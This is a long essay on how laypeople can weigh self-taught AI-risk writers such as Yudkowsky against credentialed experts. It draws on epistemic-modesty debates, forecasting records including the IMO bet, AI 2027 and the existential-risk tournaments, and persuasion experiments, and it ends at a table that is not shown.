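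Even a reader with fairly good judgement can accept more wrong theories than right ones when most of the theories she hears are wrong. Suppose strangers send her 1,000 theories, of which 5 are right, and she accepts all 5 along with one in ten of the wrong ones. She accepts about 100 wrong theories, so a theory that convinces her has only about a 5% chance of being right. For even odds, she could accept no more than one wrong theory in 200.

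Other readers can help her if their mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she passes the theories she accepts to an equally good reader, about 10 wrong ones will survive along with the 5 right ones. After a third reader, about one wrong theory will be left, and each surviving theory will have a better than 80% chance of being right. Peer review, when it works, is valuable for this reason.

The case for AI catastrophe may not belong with these letters. Critics have been attacking it for twenty years, and some specialists accept it, so its chances are surely better than 5 in 1,000. But a layperson can't work out how much better without knowing how independent those specialists were and how many others rejected it. Alexander said that he usually trusts his own reason, except against carefully constructed arguments, known to be deceptive, in fields he knows little about. A newcomer to AI risk can't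 tell whether the arguments are deceptive, but the rest of that description probably fits.

Alexander's readers challenged him. One commenter had been confused about whether machines could become generally intelligent, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did AI research. She still didn't fully understand the subject but thought she had a roughly accurate picture, and she argued that comparably educated people could do the same. Someone replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and thought global warming was a hoax. Another commenter thought ordinary people already distrust arguments too much. This commenter would gladly have accepted some extra homeopaths and terrorists in return for a more rational population, but Alexander expected many of them for each person who improved.

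The blogger Chris Hallquist said he had found that in debates such as the one over evolution, it eventually becomes clear who is right. Alexander answered that evolution is unusual because biologists and their allies have rebutted creationists point by point, whereas historians rarely do this for pseudohistory. So how well a layperson can judge an argument depends partly on whether its opponents have answered it properly. By the same reasoning, AI researchers who dismiss Yudkowsky in a sentence make it harder for the public to reject his arguments on their merits.

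Alexander did not want everyone to become helpless in this way. He wrote that people who still follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become cranks, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

### The case for modesty

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, who posts on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, defended a strong form of epistemic modesty. He argued that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of anyone else equally well placed to judge, and less weight than an expert's.

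Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because they have no more reason than the bystander to favour one estimate over the other.

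Larger groups do better still. If people's errors are unrelated and scatter evenly around the truth, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as accurate as a single guess. Lewis compares an amateur's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and nobody who can see the clock adjusts its reading to account for the sundial.

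Averaging can go badly wrong when people hold different evidence. Lewis illustrates this with a puzzle from Hal Finney. Two coins both land heads, and two people each see a different coin. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but each can now be certain that both are heads, because the other would have reported 0% after seeing tails. Lewis treats this as a technical exception, but it gives the argument norm some support, since the two people reach the truth by working out each other's evidence rather than by averaging.

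Lewis was also writing about his own side, and he thought that people who complained of arrogance among rationalists and effective altruists had a point. He denied that he was asking anyone to bow to social status. He thought the fault was great confidence combined with a poor understanding of the subject. Community members would announce a breakthrough that specialists recognised as a rough version of something their field had already discussed. Yet the same people could be strikingly deferential towards a few leaders of their own. He listed topics where he saw this happen, including free will and macroeconomics, but was reluctant to cite cases, so this is one insider's impression. His account suggests that rationalists may not seem arrogant because they lack credentials, since a professor who made the same mistakes would annoy specialists too.

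### Yudkowsky on failing institutions and status

Yudkowsky's book against modesty came out in the same year but was not simply a reply to Lewis. A commenter on Lewis's essay warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky was arguing only against this strong version of modesty. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the book's question as when, if ever, a person can justifiably act as if he knows better than society's "leading experts".

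Yudkowsky, in *Inadequate Equilibria*, answers with ideas from economics. As Scattered Thoughts' *notes on inadequate equilibria* (2017) explains, a system is efficient, relative to some observer, if it does better than that observer ever could, and exploitable if the observer can gain by outperforming it. A system can be neither efficient nor exploitable. For example, someone who correctly foresees a crash in house prices may have no way to bet on it, so the prices stay wrong and he can't profit.

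A stock price is hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. Yudkowsky argues that many institutions lack such a mechanism. The people who make a decision may gain nothing by getting it right, or the people who know the answer may be unable to convince them. Sometimes everyone would be better off under a different arrangement, but nobody can move to it alone. Yudkowsky thinks an outsider can use these conditions to predict where experts will fail. His opening example is a dispute with the Bank of Japan over monetary policy. Academic AI research in the 2000s arguably met the conditions too, because a young researcher had little to gain professionally from studying a catastrophe that most colleagues thought remote.

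Yudkowsky also thinks that much of what passes for modesty is about status. His *Hero Licensing* (2017) is an imaginary dialogue, largely written in 2014 and set in 2010, the year he began his Harry Potter novel. A sceptic doubts that the younger Yudkowsky could write an exceptionally successful piece of fan fiction and keeps returning to his lack of standing, as if he needed a licence to attempt anything so ambitious. Yudkowsky complains that such a critic isn't estimating the plan's chances and would not accept evidence about them. Some demands for credentials do fit this description. But a layperson may ask about Yudkowsky's training because he can't follow the argument, and calling that question a status game doesn't answer it. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander called the book, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance".

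Lewis's best answer to all this is to ask the critic, "How are you better?" Evidence that an institution works badly does not show that its critic would do better. A drug company may slant its research, but it still profits more easily from a drug that works, so its scientists may know more than a well-read amateur who distrusts them. The critic may also share the bias he complains of. Lewis notes that most cranks have a story about why the mainstream rejects them. Even the people he had seen others praise as successful contrarians seemed to him to be right less than half the time, though more often than chance.

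Yudkowsky's side has a good answer, part of which Lewis supplied. Before deferring, a person has to decide which experts to defer to. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. A modest outsider could choose correctly only by recognizing that the question was about physics, and for that he had to think about the subject himself. Also, if everyone deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes.

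Lewis suggests that people keep two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes everyone else's opinion into account. They can argue publicly for the first while betting on the second. Finnur Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* similarly defends independent judgement as an ideal for experts in their own field, but not for everybody. On these views, judging arguments rather than credentials suits specialists debating one another, because their agreement is stronger evidence if each has thought the question through. It suits newspaper readers much less well. Yudkowsky could also put forward an unpopular theory without being arrogant, but he would have to be much less certain of it than the title of his latest book suggests.

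### Which credential would count

A layperson who relies on credentials still has to decide which field those credentials should be in. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) examines experts who judge questions outside their own field. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and Peace, later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers found that they did not have the effects he claimed. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He thinks that when people call someone an expert in a vast discipline, they are usually describing a social position.

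Ballantyne calls questions that draw on several fields "hybridized". An expert in only one of those fields should lower her confidence in her answer unless she has a good defence, such as knowing that the other fields have nothing relevant to offer, that her own evidence settles the question, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. Psychologists have found that skills transfer best between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adapted better than others when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. In another, researchers slipped an unanswerable question in among ordinary arithmetic problems, asking the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three quarters of the schoolchildren gave a number.

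Related expertise still helps. When Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school students to interpret conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods did better than the students. A professor of machine learning who discusses human extinction may likewise be better placed than the public to judge the subject, without being a specialist in it.

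In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) argues that Geoffrey Hinton's forecasts go far beyond his expertise. Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI and a Nobel laureate, warns that AI could wipe out humanity. Cantrill had heard the journalist Ezra Klein ask Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, how he could disagree with people like Hinton, and he thinks Huang should have given this answer. In 2016 Hinton said that nobody should train any more radiologists, because he expected machines to take over reading scans. Radiologists are still at work, and Cantrill thinks Hinton was wrong because he understood image recognition but not a radiologist's job, which involves much more than reading images.

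Cantrill argues that catastrophes involve long chains of causes, and that understanding one link does not mean understanding the whole chain. He says people who fear that AI will create a new virus should ask experts on making viruses, and people who fear that it will seize nuclear weapons should ask nuclear weapons experts. He recommends a report on extinction risk by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They consulted 11 colleagues: six experts on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They consulted no AI experts, because they did not want to predict how AI would develop.

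This is a fair criticism of appeals to Hinton's name, but the RAND study can't settle the dispute. It examines what abilities an AI would need to cause various disasters but leaves open whether AI will acquire them, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about. A biologist may know exactly why making a dangerous virus is hard for people without knowing how hard it would be for a much more capable machine, and by Cantrill's own standard, guessing would take her outside her field.

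Defenders of self-taught writers can reply that no established discipline certifies expertise in extinction by AI, so everyone who gives an answer is speaking outside their field. This weakens the demand for a degree in computer science, but it gives a layperson no reason to trust Yudkowsky, who is outside his field on viruses and chip factories just as Hinton is on radiology. If there are no recognised experts, Hardwig still advises suspending judgement rather than believing whoever has thought about the matter longest.

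Ballantyne suggests that people should "never trespass alone". A writer whose question crosses several fields can ask a specialist in each to test the relevant part of his answer. In *Mind the guardrails*, Neil Levy and Varley think trespassing is justifiable more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that the trespasser has a good sense of whom to defer to and how. A self-taught writer could show publicly that he has this sense by naming the specialists who checked each step of his case and reporting where they disagreed with him. A layperson would learn more from that than from knowing that the writer had a doctorate in one of the fields, but still wouldn't know how many specialists the writer had asked.

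## The forecasting records of self-taught writers and credentialed experts

A layperson who can't follow an argument can still check whether its author's earlier predictions came true, which is why Goldman thought so highly of track records. Rationalists accept this test, and many of them attach probabilities to their beliefs, bet on them, and offer the results in place of degrees. So far the results don't clearly favour anyone. Yudkowsky's earliest forecasts about technology were badly wrong, but he later gave an AI breakthrough in mathematics a higher probability than the typical expert did. In the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, experts and skilled generalists were about equally accurate over the first three years. Their accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought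 extinction was.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and soon, and he guessed "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted someone to build a superintelligent AI first. Critics still quote this forecast. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, made it the first of six examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel understood the forecast to be a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

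In the second example, from 2001, Yudkowsky's small team guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, which was presented in its documentation as a solution to problems that no other language could realistically handle. It was not clear to Garfinkel that this work had been of much use to anyone developing AI.

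By 2008 Yudkowsky had stopped naming such dates, but he still expected a small team to make the breakthrough. In a debate with Hanson he described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a few programmers find some deep insights, write an AI that can improve its own code, and soon have something that transforms the world economy. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks the following decade favoured Hanson on this point, since developers have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

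The other three examples depend more on the reader's own views about AI. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had important gaps. He thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about consistent choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his misses into account.

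Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would surely look better. He concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on AI risk. He did not base this conclusion on Yudkowsky's schooling, and he thought some people dismissed Yudkowsky too readily for lacking credentials. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages, which he called extremely high.

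### How much the misses count

One commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to an embarrassing high school essay. Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His team had described the 2001 date as "only a guess". Garfinkel rejected the comparison to a school essay because very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then help found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also noted that the old forecast closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes today.

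Garfinkel has the stronger argument in that exchange, because a prediction stays on a forecaster's record even after he disowns it. But it also matters whether he learned from it. In a later essay, written partly as a dialogue, Yudkowsky brought up his teenage predictions himself and explained that in 1999 he had not yet read about cognitive biases or learned to put probabilities on forecasts. This partly explains his earlier mistake, but it can't show that his present forecast is free of it.

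The commenter was more persuasive about the disputed examples. Yudkowsky still believes that AI progress will be abrupt and that coherence arguments work, so he could not honestly call these views errors. A critic must first show that they are errors, and a layperson assessing that case has to judge technical arguments again.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disliked Garfinkel's review. He commented under it that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground, and that people with clean records have mostly never made a big claim. He would rely on Yudkowsky to choose which ideas deserve attention but discount his probabilities. In support, he pointed out that the effective altruism movement had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over ten years. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because some of those people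 moved by deferring to Yudkowsky. The guru's followers in Goldman's example could cite the same kind of agreement.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that the probabilities matter a great deal to anyone with money to give away. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, then preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity would make a difference in only one possible future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah believes, it could make a difference in more than half of possible futures. A donor can't work out which number to use from a writer's talent for original ideas.

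Garfinkel had estimated about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the review, and he did. He admitted that he had hardly argued for his main claim, because he had not weighed the misses against the years Yudkowsky had spent on the subject. He also regretted not explaining that his examples were simply the ones that came to mind from old papers and mailing lists he had been reading to learn the history of the field. He said he would qualify or drop the coherence example, and would claim only that high confidence in an abrupt takeoff had been unreasonable given the arguments available in the 2000s.

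He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that people can be early because they are too confident, so the first person to take an idea seriously may not be the best judge of whether it is true. This applies especially to self-taught writers on AI risk, because being early is their main substitute for a credential.

### The Bank of Japan

*Inadequate Equilibria* opens with Yudkowsky's own example of knowing better than the experts. Economists' public writing had convinced him that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was doing great damage to the Japanese economy. In 2013, under a new governor, the bank began buying assets on a far larger scale. Yudkowsky treated what followed as a vindication.

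The results can also be read less favorably. The Bank of Japan aimed for 2% inflation within about two years and failed to reach it on a lasting basis in the 2010s. Unemployment fell, but it had been falling since 2009. A sales tax increase in 2014 makes the new policy's effect even harder to judge. Defenders can answer that the economy would have done worse without the policy, which may be true, but a layperson can't look that up.

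Even if Yudkowsky was right, he was siding with one group of economists against another, so the example is evidence that amateurs can sometimes choose well between experts, not that amateurs can do without experts. He also chose this example for a book published four years after the bank changed course. Anyone who has disagreed with many institutions will have at least one such story, so readers would need to know about his other disagreements to judge how impressive this one is.

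### A gold medal in mathematics

Forecasts written down beforehand avoid much of this problem. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano compared their predictions on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Christiano is an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in computer science, and he competed in the Olympiad in 2008. His *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%.

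In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

The stake was credibility rather than money. Christiano proposed that a win should earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. This is the ratio of the probabilities they had given to what happened:

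0.16 / 0.08 = 2

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. He stood to gain little because both of them thought a gold medal unlikely.

Yudkowsky won, but his forecast gave an 84% chance to the wrong answer. His estimate was not unusually high either. One commenter on Christiano's post put the chance at 30%, and another expected most people working in deep learning to go above 16%. Christiano was uneasy about holding the more unusual opinion. He also said that the forecast mostly tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much about either man.

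Luck also played a part. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one that year. An American team coach had rated the other five as easy to medium, and earlier AI systems could already solve problems of about that difficulty. The sixth was among the three hardest since 2000, and neither model solved it. Christiano had separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. If the 2025 contest had included two hard problems, the same models might have missed gold, and Yudkowsky would then have lost the credit.

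Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky could make a riskier prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky named some events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly collect any winnings until the end was near.

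### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has many more predictions to check. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more intelligent than people by the end of the year. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Scott Alexander.

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. Their overall figure was about 65%. A simple average of the predictions would have been 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, and they did not want these to dominate the result.

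The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on a test of fixing real software faults, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors found a gap of two months at most. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations and bungled ordinary tasks. They admitted that some of these predictions were easy, and a passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it.

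A forecast's score can depend heavily on which baseline the grader chooses. The forecasters reported that progress in the length of coding tasks AI could complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

An outside count from April 2026 was broadly similar. In the *AI 2027 tracker*, a LessWrong contributor sorted 53 predictions and found 27 confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, though only 14 of these were confirmed. Four were behind, and the other 22 were only beginning to come true or were too early to test. The contributor was sympathetic to the scenario, having found it striking on first reading and thought others dismissed it too quickly, but the method is open to inspection.

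AI 2027 has a respectable forecasting record. It predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but a forecast that AI would stall that year would have been further from the truth. Its authors have also revised their forecasts in both directions, later during 2025 and then earlier in the spring of 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. However, most of the 2025 predictions extended trends that were already visible. Getting these right, including a figure for OpenAI's revenue, is little evidence for the later events that made the scenario famous, such as an ending in which AI exterminates humanity.

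### The tournament of experts and superforecasters

Yudkowsky and the *AI 2027* team chose what to predict, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the participants, 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over periods of up to two years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

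The tournament compared experts, who know a subject, with superforecasters, who have proven skill at prediction. Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. This was about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

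Both groups were therefore far less worried than Yudkowsky, and the experts may have been closer to him than experts in general would be. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) drew attention to who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The experts' 3% estimate partly reflects the views of people close to the rationalist community.

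Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who came closest, on the theory that people who do this well also tend to be right. The participants who did best gave lower risks of extinction. But the superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who often talk to each other, so the result may only reflect how well they know one another.

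The forecasts may depend on the format in which people answer. When the institute asked members of the public about the chance of extinction, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The institute did not test this effect on experts, but one of its employees expected it to be smaller for them because most had already formed an opinion.

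Participants were paid to argue for four months, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, wrote that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence according to probability theory. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

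The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these shifts often had causes other than the discussions. Of six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited as a reason the new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

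Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, while the worried group gave such reasoning more weight. This is a problem for the argument norm, because these were capable people with plenty of time, far better placed than newspaper readers, and exchanging arguments hardly changed their views. But many in both groups said they would change their estimates if their peers did, which is closer to deference.

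### Accuracy so far and the forecast of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
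|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Christiano's forecast for the gold medal was close to the experts', and Yudkowsky's was about twice as high. By Christiano's scoring rule, this result would favour Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about seven to one, but a single result is too little evidence to judge any forecaster.

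The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI may not show that they know more about it, or that people should believe them about extinction. Experts may expect fast progress in whatever field they follow, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field does move fast. On green technology, their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

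Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical member would have ranked at about the third percentile in the tournament. Laypeople therefore have good reason to listen to either group. Yet individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one projecting no change and the other projecting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, much as Lewis would have predicted, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

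The institute also found that the participants who had been most accurate so far were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions over three years are a small sample, and few of them concerned AI, so the institute could have missed a weak connection.

Near-term results are unlikely to settle much, because the participants most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed about the next few years and disagreed about what would come later. If a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give some achievement a 30% chance, its arrival is not evidence for either of them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants to find the questions that would do most to settle the dispute by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an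 AI capable of copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic.

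## Experiments on how readers weigh the source and the argument

People who hear a warning about AI are more likely to judge it by who the speaker is, how sure he sounds and what they can make of his reasoning than by his forecasting record, which few will look up. Psychologists can separate these influences by giving some people the same message from different sources, and others different messages from the same source. Their experiments suggest that people use both the source and the argument, and that the source matters most when they have little at stake or can't tell how good the argument is. Listeners trust an overconfident speaker less, but mainly after they learn that he was wrong. None of these experiments concerned AI or used a self-taught theorist as the speaker.

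### An exam next year or in ten years

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes the classic experiment, run with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recorded report arguing that all final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Half were told that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and half that any change would come in ten years, long after they had left. Half believed that the report came from a class at a local high school, and half that it came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

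The arguments also varied. The strong version gave statistics, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version used opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author's who took such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The table gives the students' average agreement on a standardised scale, where 0 is the overall average and 1 is about one standard deviation above it. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

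| Recording | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, students found strong arguments about equally convincing from schoolchildren and from the commission. Better arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 on average, and a better source raised it by only 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the better source raised agreement by 0.7. Better arguments raised it by 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

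This may help self-taught writers, but only if the listener takes seriously the warning that a machine might kill her, because otherwise it won't feel relevant. If she thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy or a problem for the next century, she resembles the students who heard about an exam in ten years. Credentials may therefore matter most when people are first deciding whether to pay attention.

The students could also all follow an argument about exams. Petty and colleagues pointed out that the two groups knew the same amount about the subject, so the difference probably came from motivation rather than ability. Most people can't follow a technical argument about AI however much they care. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) compared people who could recall a lot of relevant information with people who could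 recall little. The first group used what they knew to criticise a message they disagreed with, and hardly changed their minds. The second group relied more on outside cues and moved towards the message. People who knew less were therefore easier to persuade, which helps a self-taught writer win converts but makes their agreement weaker evidence that he is right.

The researchers chose strong arguments that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, so these were convincing but not necessarily sound. The students had no way to check the statistics, and a crank who invented impressive figures might have persuaded them just as well. The experiment therefore can't show that motivated people recognise good arguments about difficult subjects.

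Other experiments found similar patterns. Chaiken (1980) varied how likable a speaker was and how many arguments he gave. Likability influenced people with little at stake, while the number of arguments influenced people with more at stake. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, compared magazine advertisements featuring sports stars with ones featuring ordinary people. The endorser mattered more to readers who cared less about the product.

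The most useful finding for a writer without a degree may be that strong arguments made the speaker seem more qualified. Students rated his qualifications on a scale from 1 to 11, and the average was 7.6 when his arguments were strong and 4.9 when they were weak. The source made a smaller difference, with an average of 6.8 among students who heard that the report came from the commission and 5.7 among those who heard that it came from the high school class. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* suggests that listeners sometimes infer from good arguments that the speaker is an expert and then believe him for that reason. In a further study it reports, the arguments affected people's attitudes partly by changing how expert the source seemed. A self-taught writer can apparently earn some of the credibility that a degree would have given him, but only from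 listeners who think his arguments are good.

### Arguments that readers can take either way

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, also used strong and weak messages, but added an ambiguous one. They also varied the importance of the task and the source's credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a source to be. Readers who thought the task unimportant went by the source alone. Readers who thought it important and got a clearly strong or weak message went by the arguments alone if these clashed with the source's credibility, as when a credible source argued badly. If there was no clash, the source and the arguments each influenced readers independently.

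When the task was important and the message ambiguous, readers again used both the source and the arguments. They thought about the arguments, but thought more favourably of them when the source was credible. The source affected how they judged the argument and also gave them a separate reason to accept or reject the conclusion.

Arguments about machines that don't yet exist are often ambiguous in this way. Nobody can examine a superhuman AI to find out what it wants, so writers use analogies, thought experiments and extrapolations from existing systems. Suppose an essay argues that a machine trained to please people would end up wanting something else, but skips a few steps. A reader may assume a famous professor knows the missing steps and left them out for brevity, but decide that an author with no degree has overlooked a hole in his argument. Either way, she will probably feel that she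 has judged the essay on its merits.

This is a problem for the argument norm. Yudkowsky argues from probability that a listener can set authority aside once she knows how good an argument is, but her impression of an ambiguous argument already depends partly on who made it. If she then gives the author's credentials separate weight, she counts them twice. She could avoid this by reading the essay before finding out who wrote it. Still, her reaction can be reasonable, since a professor of the subject may be more likely to know the steps missing from the argument.

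*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) put college students in a happy or sad mood before they read a message from a highly credible source. When the message was ambiguous, the source's credibility had more influence on the sad students and biased their thoughts about the message. A prediction of human extinction might well sadden its readers, but the result may not apply to them, because the students' mood was set before they read the message and had nothing to do with it.

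Lisa Scharrer and colleagues compared laypeople's reactions to science articles written for the public and for experts. After reading the popular articles, the laypeople agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them. But a simpler article doesn't give readers the training to find its mistakes. People who have read one popular book about AI risk, or one popular article dismissing the risk, may therefore be too sure that they can judge its argument.

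### Strong evidence from a doubtful source

Petty and colleagues treated the source and the argument largely as alternatives, one of which dominates depending on how much a listener cares. Probability theory requires listeners to combine them. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument content and argument source*, set out how. When a source reports some evidence for a claim, the listener has to allow for the possibility that the source is unreliable:

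P(report | claim) = P(report | claim, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

She makes the same calculation for the case where the claim is false, then compares the two results. Suppose she gives a claim a 50% chance and hears a report of conclusive evidence for it. A reliable source would give this report if and only if the claim were true, while an unreliable source would give it half the time either way. If she thinks the source is 60% likely to be reliable, the chance of hearing the report is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is false. She should now give the claim an 80% chance.

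The table compares this with a more reliable source and with weak evidence, which a reliable source would report 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false.

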